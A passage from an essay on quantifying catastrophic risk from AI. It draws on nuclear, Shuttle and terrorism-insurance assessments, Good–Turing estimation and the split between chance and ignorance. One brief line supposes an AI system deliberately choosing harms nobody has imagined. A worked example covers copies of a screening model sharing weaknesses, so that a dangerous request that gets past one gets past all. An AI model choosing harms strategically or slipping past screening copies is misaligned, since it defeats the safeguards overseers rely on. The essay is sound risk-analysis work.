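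Their argument is partly right, because a list's incompleteness is not in itself a reason for or against caution. A critic has to give some reason to think that more is missing on one side. Caution also has unlisted consequences. A country that delays a new system might later face a pandemic that the system could have helped to stop, or find that a less careful developer has built it first. Still, critics can often give such a reason, because the consequences of carrying on as before are usually more familiar than those of something new.

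### Estimating the unseen from past surprises

Kaplan and Garrick's evidence also leaves out past surprises, which are evidence about how many more are coming. When an unlisted accident happens, analysts add it to the list, and the residual category again shows no events. Suppose an industry has two unlisted accidents in 40 years. Once analysts have listed both, the residual category shows no events in 40 years, and starting from Gamma(0.5, 0) gives a mean frequency of 0.0125 a year. Yet the industry has averaged one surprise every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. Several fields have a history of accidents that their scenario lists missed.

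Good–Turing estimation makes use of such a history. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a type nobody has seen before. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Here is an invented log of 50 AI incidents:

| Type of incident | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Leak of confidential data | 20 |
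| Harmful medical advice | 14 |
| Agent deletes a user's files | 8 |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | 5 |
| Three other types, once each | 3 |

Three types appear exactly once in the log of 50 incidents, so the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 3 in 50, or 6%. This estimate comes from removing each incident in turn and checking whether the other 49 include one of the same type. They do for 47 of the incidents. Each of the remaining three would have been a new type to someone who had seen only the other 49.

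The same reasoning gives 2 in 40 years, or 0.05 a year, for the industry with two surprises, each seen once. This is four times the figure from the perfect record.

Analysts may list a type of incident before anyone has seen it, so an estimate for the residual category should count only incidents that were missing from the list when they happened. If analysts had listed in advance one of the three types seen only once, the estimate would fall to 2 in 50.

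The result depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides the types. If the eight file deletions had eight different causes and the analyst counted each as its own type, there would be 11 types seen once, and the estimate would rise to 22%. The method also assumes that future incidents will come from the same mixture of types as past ones, but a much more capable AI system could suddenly change that mixture.

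For catastrophic risk, the worst problem is that the estimate covers only frequency, not severity. All 50 incidents in the log could be minor, so the 6% chance of a new type of incident can't be used as the chance of a new type of disaster. Estimating the chance of an unseen type of catastrophe would require a log of catastrophes, and with no entries in that log, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

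### Dark speculation

Even if nobody can measure the residual category, people can shrink it by imagining more scenarios. Kaplan recommended a technique from a Russian theory of invention, in which the analyst stops asking what could go wrong and asks, "If I wanted to make something go wrong, how could I do it?" *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that institutions do this kind of imagining for advanced AI year after year, and that insurance experts quantify the results.

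They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Events can move between these categories in only one direction, since someone may imagine an unimagined event and an imagined event may one day happen. Each new scenario therefore removes something from the third, residual category without it having to happen first.

Their mathematical model treats each type of catastrophe as a running balance that is subject to sudden losses:

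X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t))

The first term is a steady trend and the second is small random movement. Each Z is the loss from one catastrophe, and N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t. The model focuses on the jumps rather than the gradual terms. If an average of λ jumps occur a year, with an average loss of ξ each, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. In a triplet, λ would be the frequency and ξ the average consequence. Losses from separate types add up, so the total risk is the sum of the observed, imagined and unimagined parts.

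In each round of the procedure, an agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist makes a nerve agent with the help of an AI system and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in those cars before the subway shuts down. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, then estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The agency combines their figures with estimates for real past events, publishes the result and starts on another story.

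Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and the underwriters apart because a vivid story can make an unlikely event feel likely, and its author is badly placed to notice. Independent underwriters can give a story about the end of the world a frequency close to zero, so the procedure could lower estimates of AI risk as well as raise them.

The model for this approach is an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes it in detail. Congress set up a terrorism insurance programme in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. The Treasury has collected data from insurers every year since 2016, and as part of the exercise insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary attack. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017. In one scenario, a car bomb containing radioactive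 caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the amount of explosive and the wind direction specified. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. Estimated losses from an imagined attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion. The whole insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

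The terrorism exercise is good evidence that insurers can estimate the cost of an event that has never happened. It is weaker evidence for dark speculation as a whole, because insurers assume the attack happens and estimate only the losses. They don't estimate its frequency, which is the harder part of the triplet for AI. According to the 2026 essay, underwriting would calm exaggerated fears of AI by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. That benefit depends on frequency estimates, so the terrorism exercise can't show whether underwriting would provide it.

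*Dark Speculation* also contains a proof that analysts who don't speculate will underestimate the risk. If they notice only a share π of the imagined risks by casual reflection, their error is (π − 1) × λ × ξ, where λ × ξ is the expected yearly loss from those risks. As an invented example, suppose imagined catastrophes occur once in 500 years and cost $500 billion each, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Analysts who notice 30% of this risk will underestimate the total by $700 million a year.

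This result is limited because the proof measures error against the underwriters' own estimate. If that estimate is ten times too high, the analysts who ignored most of it may be closer to the truth. The paper also assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. That might hold for car bombs, since insurers know a lot about damaged buildings, but underwriters estimating an AI catastrophe would probably read the same few experts and make the same mistakes.

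The argument that underwriters will correct alarming stories depends on an even stronger assumption, that they estimate frequency more accurately for larger imagined catastrophes. The opposite seems more likely, since the largest catastrophes have the fewest precedents.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. They assume that catastrophes occur independently, although one attack may inspire the next and a failed power grid may cause banks to fail. They also leave out strategic behavior, such as an AI system deliberately choosing harms nobody has imagined. They warn that people who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not yet imagined.

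The model can't correct that overconfidence, because it takes the unimagined part of the risk as given instead of estimating it. After a hundred rounds, the agency would have a hundred more scenarios and no idea how many were left. It could get a rough indication by having teams write scenarios independently and applying Good–Turing estimation to the results. If nearly every new scenario repeated one another team had already written, the teams would be running out of ideas, though they might all still have the same blind spot.

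## How well did scenario lists foresee accidents in other fields?

We can't test a list of AI catastrophes against history, because none has happened. Nuclear reactors and spacecraft have had serious accidents, so we can compare analysts' earlier estimates with what happened.

### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's WASH-1400 study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, with error bounds of a factor of five in either direction, from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. In 1977 the commission set up an outside group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated". They couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

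The reviewers blamed sparse failure data, poor statistics, and common-cause failures that Rasmussen's team had been unable to quantify. The team had sorted accidents into categories by size and added to each category 10% of the probability of its neighbours. If a category had a tiny probability of its own, nearly all of its final figure came from its neighbours. The reviewers called this "arbitrary, unnecessary, and plain wrong", even though it made reactors look more dangerous. The team had also ignored people's ability to improvise. During a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, operators had found makeshift ways to keep the core cool.

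Lewis and colleagues accepted that no set of trees can be complete in a mathematical sense. They asked instead whether WASH-1400 had missed any scenario big enough to double the total risk. Nobody had found one in the three years since the study, but some of the reviewers still had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

Six months later, in March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Pumps stopped, a relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and turned down the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had included this kind of accident in its list. It had also identified small losses of coolant, unplanned shutdowns and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were neglecting all three.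 But according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Rasmussen's team left out one of the accident's main causes, the poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, when it estimated how often emergency cooling would fail.

At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded its diesel generators. A single earthquake had disabled both of the power sources that the WASH-1400 fault tree joined with an AND gate. Rasmussen's team had considered earthquakes and floods, but concluded that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, which the Lewis group doubted. John Garrick, who devised the triplet with Kaplan, later identified a smaller gap. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* (2018), he traces the loss of cooling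 at one reactor to a poor understanding of how its valves would behave in degraded conditions.

Whether the 1975 estimate was too low depends on what we count. Three of the comparisons below come from Benjamin and colleagues. Of the remaining two, one counts each melted core at Fukushima separately, and the other leaves out other countries because WASH-1400 covered only American reactors.

| What to count | Number | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
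|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Accidents worldwide from known risks | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | about 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |

The third row excludes Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where operators took dangerous actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time did not cover. That row is a reasonable check on the team's arithmetic, but it can't show whether the list was complete because it excludes unforeseen accidents. The second row has the opposite bias because its period ends soon after an accident. Benjamin and colleagues use it because the early years are the best evidence of the risk in 1975, before the industry had learned from its accidents. They conclude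 that the true risk then was four to ten times the estimate.

The worldwide accident rate falls inside the 1975 range, near the top, while the rate for melted cores falls outside it. So even the reviewers' complaint about the error bounds is hard to settle from the record. With only three accidents, chance also matters. If the true frequency were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, there would still be about a 4% chance of three or more in 15,000 reactor-years. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the 1975 figure was most likely 12 times too *high*. That is much harder to reconcile with the record, because at a rate that low the chance of three or more accidents would be less than one in a thousand.

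### The Space Shuttle

NASA's administrator stopped this kind of analysis in the Apollo years because he feared that its numbers "could do irreparable harm". One analysis had put the chance of a successful Moon mission below 5%, according to Jones in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. Apollo went on to land six crews on the Moon, which seemed to justify his decision.

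NASA needed a risk estimate for the Shuttle anyway, because it planned to launch a space probe containing plutonium from it. The first study found that the greatest danger came from the solid-fuel boosters, a type of rocket that had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA set this record aside and assumed a failure rate of one in 1,000, or even one in 10,000.

In January 1986 a booster seal failed and the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, and managers at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman preferred a safety officer's count of earlier rockets, which showed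 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. He thought great care might bring a booster's failure rate below one in 100.

The managers' number is poor evidence against scenario lists because it didn't come from one. Analysts had listed booster failure and ranked it first, and NASA then assigned it an invented frequency.

A 1998 assessment, which put the risk at one in 234 per flight, is a fairer test. In 2003 Columbia broke up on re-entry because foam from its fuel tank had punctured a wing during launch. Part of this risk was new, because in the late 1990s a federal directive had led NASA to stop using Freon to apply the foam, and more debris then began to hit the spacecraft. Benjamin and colleagues report that this change raised the total risk by about 80%.

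NASA later built a much fuller model. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues put the risk per flight at one in 85, with a 90% range from one in 59 to one in 123. They noted that this agreed well with the record of two losses in 129 flights, or one in 65. But they knew about both accidents when they built the model, so the agreement doesn't show that they could have predicted either.

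*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) then used the model to estimate the risk of the earlier flights. Benjamin and colleagues give the result for the first flight as one in 12. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper account that gives one in 9 for each of the first nine flights and one in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the flight on which Challenger was lost. At those odds, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was only about 7%, so either the early crews were lucky or the hindsight estimates are somewhat too high.

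To see what the model would have shown if neither accident had happened, Benjamin also lowered the figures for booster failure and launch debris to their modern values. This reduced the estimated risk of the first flight from one in 12 to one in 42. By Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time.

Those two rows account for the whole difference. Neither failure was a complete surprise, because hot gas had damaged booster seals and foam had hit the spacecraft on earlier flights. As at Three Mile Island, the analysts' biggest errors were in the frequencies of scenarios they could already have named. A residual category for unlisted scenarios would not have corrected these errors, so analysts who want to allow for them also have to widen the distributions for the named scenarios.

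One reason new rockets fail more often than predicted, according to Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, is that analysts often model a rocket as it will be once engineers have fixed its early faults. Another is that analysts concentrate on hardware. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, found that human mistakes lay behind most of the failures they reviewed. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had typed a zero instead of a one in the rocket's flight software and several people missed chances to catch the mistake.

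### Why people don't notice missing branches

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice gaps in a list. They showed people a tree diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. One group saw the full tree, while another saw it with three branches removed and should have counted those causes under "all other problems".

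| Cause | Full tree | Tree with three branches removed |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Ignition system | 14% | not shown |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Vandalism | 5% | not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

If the second group had noticed what was missing, it would have given "all other problems" about 47%, the original 8% plus the probabilities of the three missing branches, but it gave 14%. The group assigned most of the missing probability to the causes still listed. Professional mechanics made the same mistake, and asking people to think about what the tree left out helped only partly. Splitting one branch into two also made people think it caused more of the failures.

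Later researchers disagreed about the reason. Edward Hirt and John Castellan (1988) argued that people may have reclassified the missing causes rather than forgotten them, for instance by treating an ignition fault as a battery problem. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo (1988) found the same bias in hospitality managers and attributed it mainly to causes not coming to mind. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) proposed that people start by giving every branch an equal share and then adjust too little. Each explanation probably accounts for some of the effect, and under all three, the person who draws the tree influences the estimates.

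Reactor analysts can fairly object that they spend years looking for missing branches, while these participants spent a few minutes with a diagram someone else had drawn. This objection is weaker for AI, where researchers often give experts a finished list of risks and ask for probabilities.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

An assessment can also go wrong through a bad theory, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed that this possibility limits how much anyone can learn from a very low estimate. One of their main examples was the claim that a particle collider had almost no chance of destroying the Earth. If X is the disaster and A means that the analysis is sound, then:

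P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility that the analysis is sound contributes about one in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes ten in a million, for a total of about 11 in a million. Even if more work on the calculation reduced the analysts' own figure to one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million.

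Experts do make mistakes of this kind. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release as much energy as about six million tons of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion, but it did, and the energy released was equal to about 15 million tons.

The weakest number in the calculation is the 1%. Finding a flaw in an analysis only returns us to the probability we assigned before reading it, which for a collider might be far below 1%. Flaws that exaggerate a risk also don't cancel out flaws that understate it. If the estimate is one in a million, correcting an exaggeration can lower it by at most one in a million, while correcting an underestimate could raise it by thousands of times as much.

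A second analysis helps if it is independent of the first. Two independent analyses that each have a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw have only a one in a million chance of both being flawed. But people studying the same system tend to share assumptions.

This argument makes little difference to high estimates. If an assessment puts the risk from an AI system at 5%, and there is a one in ten chance that it is flawed and the risk is really 10%, the total rises only to 5.5%. A developer who claims a risk of one in a million has a much harder claim to defend. If the risk would be 1% given a flaw, the chance of a flaw has to be below one in 10,000 to keep the total under two in a million.

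### What the assessments achieved

The Lewis group harshly criticised WASH-1400 but recommended that regulators use its method more. Where data were too thin for good numbers, the group thought analysts should still draw the trees, "without pressure to quantify", to see how accidents could unfold. In 1988, after risk assessments using such trees had identified a total loss of alternating current as an important route to a core melt, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required American plants to show that they could cope with one for several hours. The same kind of blackout at Fukushima lasted more than a week.

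The Shuttle model was also useful, though it came late. In the 2006 version, launch debris was the most dangerous scenario, with a probability of one in 250 per flight. The loss of Columbia had prompted NASA to reduce the loss of foam and give crews ways to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit, or to wait for rescue, and by 2009 the figure had fallen to one in 840. The model showed how much these changes helped, and that strikes by tiny meteoroids and orbital debris were now the largest risk.

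Garrick championed the method for over half a century, yet he named incompleteness as the criticism that "stands out over all others". He thought fixing it was mostly a matter of will. Analysts already knew how to include several reactors failing together, damaged roads and power lines, and the steps by which a plant recovers, but they often left these out because regulations didn't require them. He also listed machine superintelligence among the hazards that risk analysts should try to quantify. His fix would help with AI scenarios that people have thought of but neglected. It would help much less with scenarios nobody has imagined, and for AI there may be many more of them.

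### Which lessons apply to AI

The fault tree experiments, the argument about flawed analyses and the story of the Shuttle boosters all concern the people who make estimates, so they apply directly to AI. AI companies assess their own products while competing to release them, and they too have reasons to prefer a low estimate of risk.

The right size for the correction is less clear. Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the calculated risk of any new system. For a mature system with at least 125 successful uses, the margin can be zero. For new technology built under significant time pressure, where cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety, it is about four times the calculated risk. Under extreme pressure it can reach nine times. Frontier AI seems to fit one of the last two descriptions, so adding the margin would raise a calculated risk of one in 1,000 to one in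 200 or one in 100. The direction of this correction is more trustworthy than its size, because the factor of nine comes from a single family of Soviet rockets, whose calculated risk rested on far better data than anyone has for AI.

Rockets became safer because engineers fixed the cause of each failure and then flew much the same rocket again. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a rocket typically halved after about 40 flights. But AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may fail in ways the old one couldn't. Nobody can plan to learn from the first few catastrophes, either, if each kills millions of people.

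Developers can still learn from smaller incidents if they treat them as warnings. NASA officials saw damaged seals on flights that landed safely and took the landings as evidence that the damage was tolerable. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. Paté-Cornell describes the same mistake on the BP oil rig that blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, where the crew hoped their luck would last after several near misses.

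## How much of the uncertainty is chance and how much is ignorance?

How reassuring a run of safe years is depends on whether the uncertainty beforehand came from chance or from ignorance. Imagine two machines. Engineers have run the old machine in such large numbers that they know it has an accident about once in a hundred years. The new machine may have a design flaw. Its engineers think there is a 10% probability that the flaw exists, in which case the machine will have an accident about once in ten years. Without the flaw, it will never have one. Both machines have an average frequency of 0.01 accidents a year, but they have little else in common:

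| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average frequency per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of an accident in 50 years | 39% | 10% |
| Average frequency after 20 years without an accident | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| Average frequency after one accident | 0.01 | 0.1 |

At a constant frequency φ, the chance of at least one accident in T years is 1 − e^(−φT). For the old machine over 50 years, this is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. For the new machine, the chance is about 10%, the probability that it is flawed, because a flawed machine would almost certainly have an accident in that time and a sound one could not. Both machines average half an accident in 50 years, but the new machine would probably have about five if it is flawed and would have none if it is sound.

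The old machine's engineers learn nothing new from twenty years without a failure. If the new machine were flawed, it would have had only a 14% chance of lasting that long, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that it is flawed falls from 10% to 1.5%.

The uncertainty about the old machine is all aleatory (due to chance), while the uncertainty about the new one is almost all epistemic (due to ignorance). An inspection could nearly settle whether the new machine will have an accident, but the old machine's owner can only add barriers or accept the risk.

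### Keeping the two kinds apart

Analysts can keep chance and ignorance separate by running a Monte Carlo simulation as two nested loops. The outer loop draws a value for each quantity the analyst doesn't know. For the new machine, about 300 of 3,000 draws would give a frequency of 0.1, and the rest would give zero. For each draw, the inner loop simulates chance, for instance by generating 3,000 histories of 50 years at that frequency and recording the share that contain an accident. That share will be close to 99% for about 300 of the draws and zero for the rest.

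If the analyst instead merges all nine million histories, 10% of them contain an accident. That figure is correct, but it would be the same for a machine known to average one accident every 480 years. The analyst can't tell from the merged figure alone whether an inspection is worthwhile or how far to revise the estimate after a decade without an accident. In a full risk assessment, keeping the results separate gives Kaplan and Garrick's family of risk curves, while merging them leaves only the average curve.

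*Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012) reports a calculation of this size for a weld in a reactor's cooling system. The model calculates when a crack starts, how deep it grows in 60 years and what pressure the weld can then withstand. Several inputs could belong in either loop. For example, the stress that welding leaves in the metal looks like chance because it varies from weld to weld, but it also looks like ignorance because any particular weld has a definite stress that nobody has measured.

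The team sorted the same inputs in seven ways. The merged curve was practically identical each time, and the crack went through the pipe wall in about 17% of all runs. The separated results changed a great deal. One cautious measure, the average pressure that the weld could withstand with 95% confidence, varied by more than 30 megapascals, about twice the reactor's operating pressure. Separating the loops therefore gives a decision maker more information, but some of it depends on labels that competent engineers could assign differently.

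### Ignorance shared between copies

Ignorance also links events that would otherwise be independent. Suppose a company uses copies of one AI model to screen out dangerous requests. It thinks the copies all miss the same share of dangerous requests, either one in 1,000 or one in ten, and considers the two rates equally likely. The average of the two rates is 5.05%.

If two copies check each request, squaring the average suggests that both will miss 0.26% of dangerous requests. The company should instead square each possible rate and then take the average:

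(0.001² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.005

The answer is 0.5%, about twice as high. With ten copies, the shortcut is too low by a factor of about 460.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently once the miss rate is known. Because the company doesn't know the rate, a miss by one copy makes the higher rate much more believable and raises the expected miss rate for the next copy from 5% to 9.9%. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warn in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that analysts may overlook this kind of dependence if they mistake ignorance for chance. Copies of one model also share weaknesses, so a request that gets past one may get past them all, and such common-cause failures would raise the risk further.

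Shared ignorance doesn't always raise the risk. Suppose 1,000 copies each face one dangerous request. If the company knew that the miss rate was 5.05%, it could expect about 50 misses and would almost certainly see between 30 and 70. Given what it actually knows, it should expect either about one miss or about 100, with an 18% chance of none at all. Seeing none would be practically impossible at a known rate of 5.05%. Treating ignorance as chance therefore exaggerates the danger when a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, and understates it when several safeguards have to fail together.

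Since the copies share one miss rate, a test of any copy is evidence about all of them. If a copy catches 50 dangerous test requests in a row, the expected miss rate falls from 5% to about 0.15%, provided the tests resemble the requests the copies will face in use.

The same ignorance can affect every year, just as it can affect every copy. An engineer who is unsure how strong a building is will be equally unsure next year, so the years are not independent trials. Beck (2022), in *On the ergodicity assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*, reports that earlier researchers found the error from treating them as independent to be negligible when the annual rate of collapse is small, but warns that it could be significant over a building's lifetime. The error also grows over time in the example of the two machines. Each has about a 1% chance of an accident in the first year, but over 50 years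 their chances differ by a factor of four.

### What "frequency" means for something that happens once

All these calculations assume that there is a frequency the analyst doesn't fully know. For an event that can happen only once, Kaplan and Garrick imagined repetitions and considered the resulting frequency an objective number.

How much of the uncertainty is chance depends on what changes between repetitions. If every repetition began with exactly the same world, nearly all of them would presumably end the same way. The frequency of an AI catastrophe would then be close to zero or one, and almost all our uncertainty would be ignorance of which. If the repetitions also varied who ran the AI companies and which research ideas came first, the frequency could be anywhere in between. Kaplan and Garrick's definition doesn't specify which kind of repetition to imagine. Unwin and colleagues note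 that, outside quantum physics, people call an uncertainty irreducible more because reducing it is impractical than because it is impossible in principle.

Natural disasters raise the same problem. At Åknes in Norway, up to 100 million cubic metres of rock could slide off a mountainside and threaten Geiranger, a major tourist site. The same rock can't fall twice, and *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters* uses the case to argue that it is a mistake to interpret probabilities as frequencies when data are so limited.

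Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen take a more practical view. A modeller should call an uncertainty epistemic if they see a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if they don't. The division then depends on the model. A developer who only counts an AI system's harmful answers may treat each one as chance, while a researcher who can study the system's internal workings may try to explain the same answers. Lecture slides by Chabridon (2020) attribute the division more to the analyst's choice than to nature. The US National Academies, reviewing guidance on earthquake hazards, similarly found the division ambiguous because it depends on the model selected. George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer who worked on the same problem, treated chance as part of the analyst's model of the world and used degrees of belief to express uncertainty about whether that model was right.

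Aven, in *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, is stricter and accepts a frequency only where the analyst can justify a population of similar cases, such as many valves of one design. He would not define a frequency for a terrorist attack, because he thinks it would have no meaning. An analyst can still give a degree of belief that an attack will happen, but can't be uncertain about that number, because it describes the analyst's state of mind and there is no true value to discover.

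Another of his papers, *A conceptual framework for risk assessment and risk management* (Aven, 2010), shows that an assessment without frequencies loses the range around its result. It analyses a liquefied gas plant near Stavanger in Norway, where people might die if gas leaked, failed to ignite at once and ignited later. With illustrative probabilities of 0.5% for the leak, 70% for no immediate ignition and 20% for later ignition, the chance of at least one death is 0.07%. Aven then repeats the analysis with an unknown frequency for each step and a range around each number. A simulation with 1,000 draws gives results from about 0.02% to 0.16%, and the average is still 0.07%.

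Aven prefers the simpler version for one-time decisions because the extra layer adds work and he sees no decisive benefit. He accepts that frequencies can be worth the effort when analysts will keep updating them with operating data. By that standard, a frequency makes sense for data leaks from AI systems, which happen often and in similar ways. A frequency is doubtful for a catastrophe that kills millions, because there is no population of similar cases and nobody plans to update the estimate after the first such event.

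### Per interaction, per model or per year

Even when a frequency makes sense, its size depends on what counts as one trial. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) compares this to a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that it rains for 40% of the day. On the second reading, some rain is almost certain. Similarly, an AI system can have a tiny chance of causing harm in any one interaction but a large chance of causing some harm over a year.

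Suppose a model handles a billion interactions a day, each with a one in a trillion chance of starting a catastrophe, and that its developer replaces it every four months with another that is equally dangerous:

| Unit | Expected catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One interaction | 0.000000000001 | one in a trillion |
| One model (four months) | 0.12 | 11% |
| One year | 0.37 | 31% |

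All three rows describe the same risk, but a company that wanted to look safe would report the first. It could do so because the EU's AI law leaves part of the assessment to companies. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of convenient choice "risk hacking". A company might also assign a frequency of zero to any harm absent from its data, which would reward it for collecting less data. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make such choices easier to spot.

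Converting between the rows is simple only if each interaction is a separate gamble. If the danger instead lies in the model itself, the choice of unit also determines what counts as chance. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw. That 10% is a frequency for a regulator concerned with all the models companies will release over several decades. But a single finished model either has the flaw or doesn't, so for its developer the 10% reflects ignorance.

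Suppose the new machine's makers replace it every year with a design that has its own 10% chance of the flaw, whatever happened with earlier designs. The chance of an accident in 50 years rises from 10% to 38%, almost the same as for the old machine. Twenty years without an accident would also be no evidence about whether the next design has the flaw. AI models probably fall between these two cases, because developers reuse training methods and data, so some flaws will carry over and others will be new. Anyone who estimates the risk over several decades has to judge how much carries over.

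### When the model of the accident is wrong

The ranges in the gas plant example cover the numbers in the event tree, but the tree itself could be wrong. In the real assessment, Aven writes, the analysts assumed that if a passing ship hit a gas tanker at the quay, the gas would ignite immediately. They therefore didn't consider a cloud of gas drifting towards the neighbours, and they didn't explain how such cold, heavy gas would catch fire at once. When an engineering contractor updated the assessment with the plant's detailed design, the estimated frequency of accidents killing at least 100 people went up by a factor of 56.

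One response, which Aven attributes to Apostolakis, is to average the rival models' probabilities, weighted by the analyst's degree of belief in each model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula for flawed analyses works the same way. A hypothetical analyst is 80% confident in a model where an AI catastrophe requires several unrelated safeguards to fail, which gives a probability of 0.01% a year, and 20% confident in a model where one flaw defeats every safeguard, which gives 2% a year. The weighted probability is about 0.4% a year, and 98% of it comes from the model the analyst considers less likely.

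Aven would show each model's result as well as the weighted one, since a reader who sees only 0.4% can't know that neither model predicts it. The weights are also hard to interpret if both models are false. He thinks analysts should improve an inadequate model rather than add an error term for whatever it gets wrong. That advice works for gas plants, where records from similar plants can show how far off the model is, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes.

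Aven also wants analysts to report the knowledge behind each probability. In the 1970s, an analyst might have given offshore divers a 1% chance of health problems over the next 30 years, since nothing strongly suggested otherwise. Many divers later became seriously ill. From the number alone, a reader could not have told this estimate from one based on decades of medical records. Aven suggests rating the uncertainty behind a number as high if the assumptions are strong simplifications, the data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or the phenomenon is poorly understood. Any one of these conditions justifies a high rating if the result is sensitive to it, and estimates of AI catastrophe usually meet all four.

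Sometimes an analyst doesn't know what the possible outcomes or mechanisms are. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) treats this as separate from ordinary epistemic uncertainty, because the analyst can't specify even a plausible range. Scenarios in the residual category are of this kind, and neither loop of a simulation can sample them because nobody has described them.

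### Ranges instead of a single distribution

Not every decision needs a family of curves. In *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (1996), Paté-Cornell described six levels of detail at which an analyst can treat uncertainty. The examples here are invented:

| Level | What the analyst reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A danger exists | AI could help someone release a pathogen |
| 1 | The worst case | 500 million people could die |
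| 2 | A plausible upper bound | More than 10 million deaths are very unlikely |
| 3 | A best estimate | The most likely number of deaths this year is zero |
| 4 | One risk curve | The probability of a million deaths or more this year is 0.1% |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | With 90% confidence, such attacks occur less than once in 500 years |

Level 0 is enough if a cheap remedy exists, because nobody needs a probability to justify it. Level 3 is useless for rare catastrophes because their most likely death toll is always zero. The merged simulation is a level 4 analysis, and the separated one is level 5.

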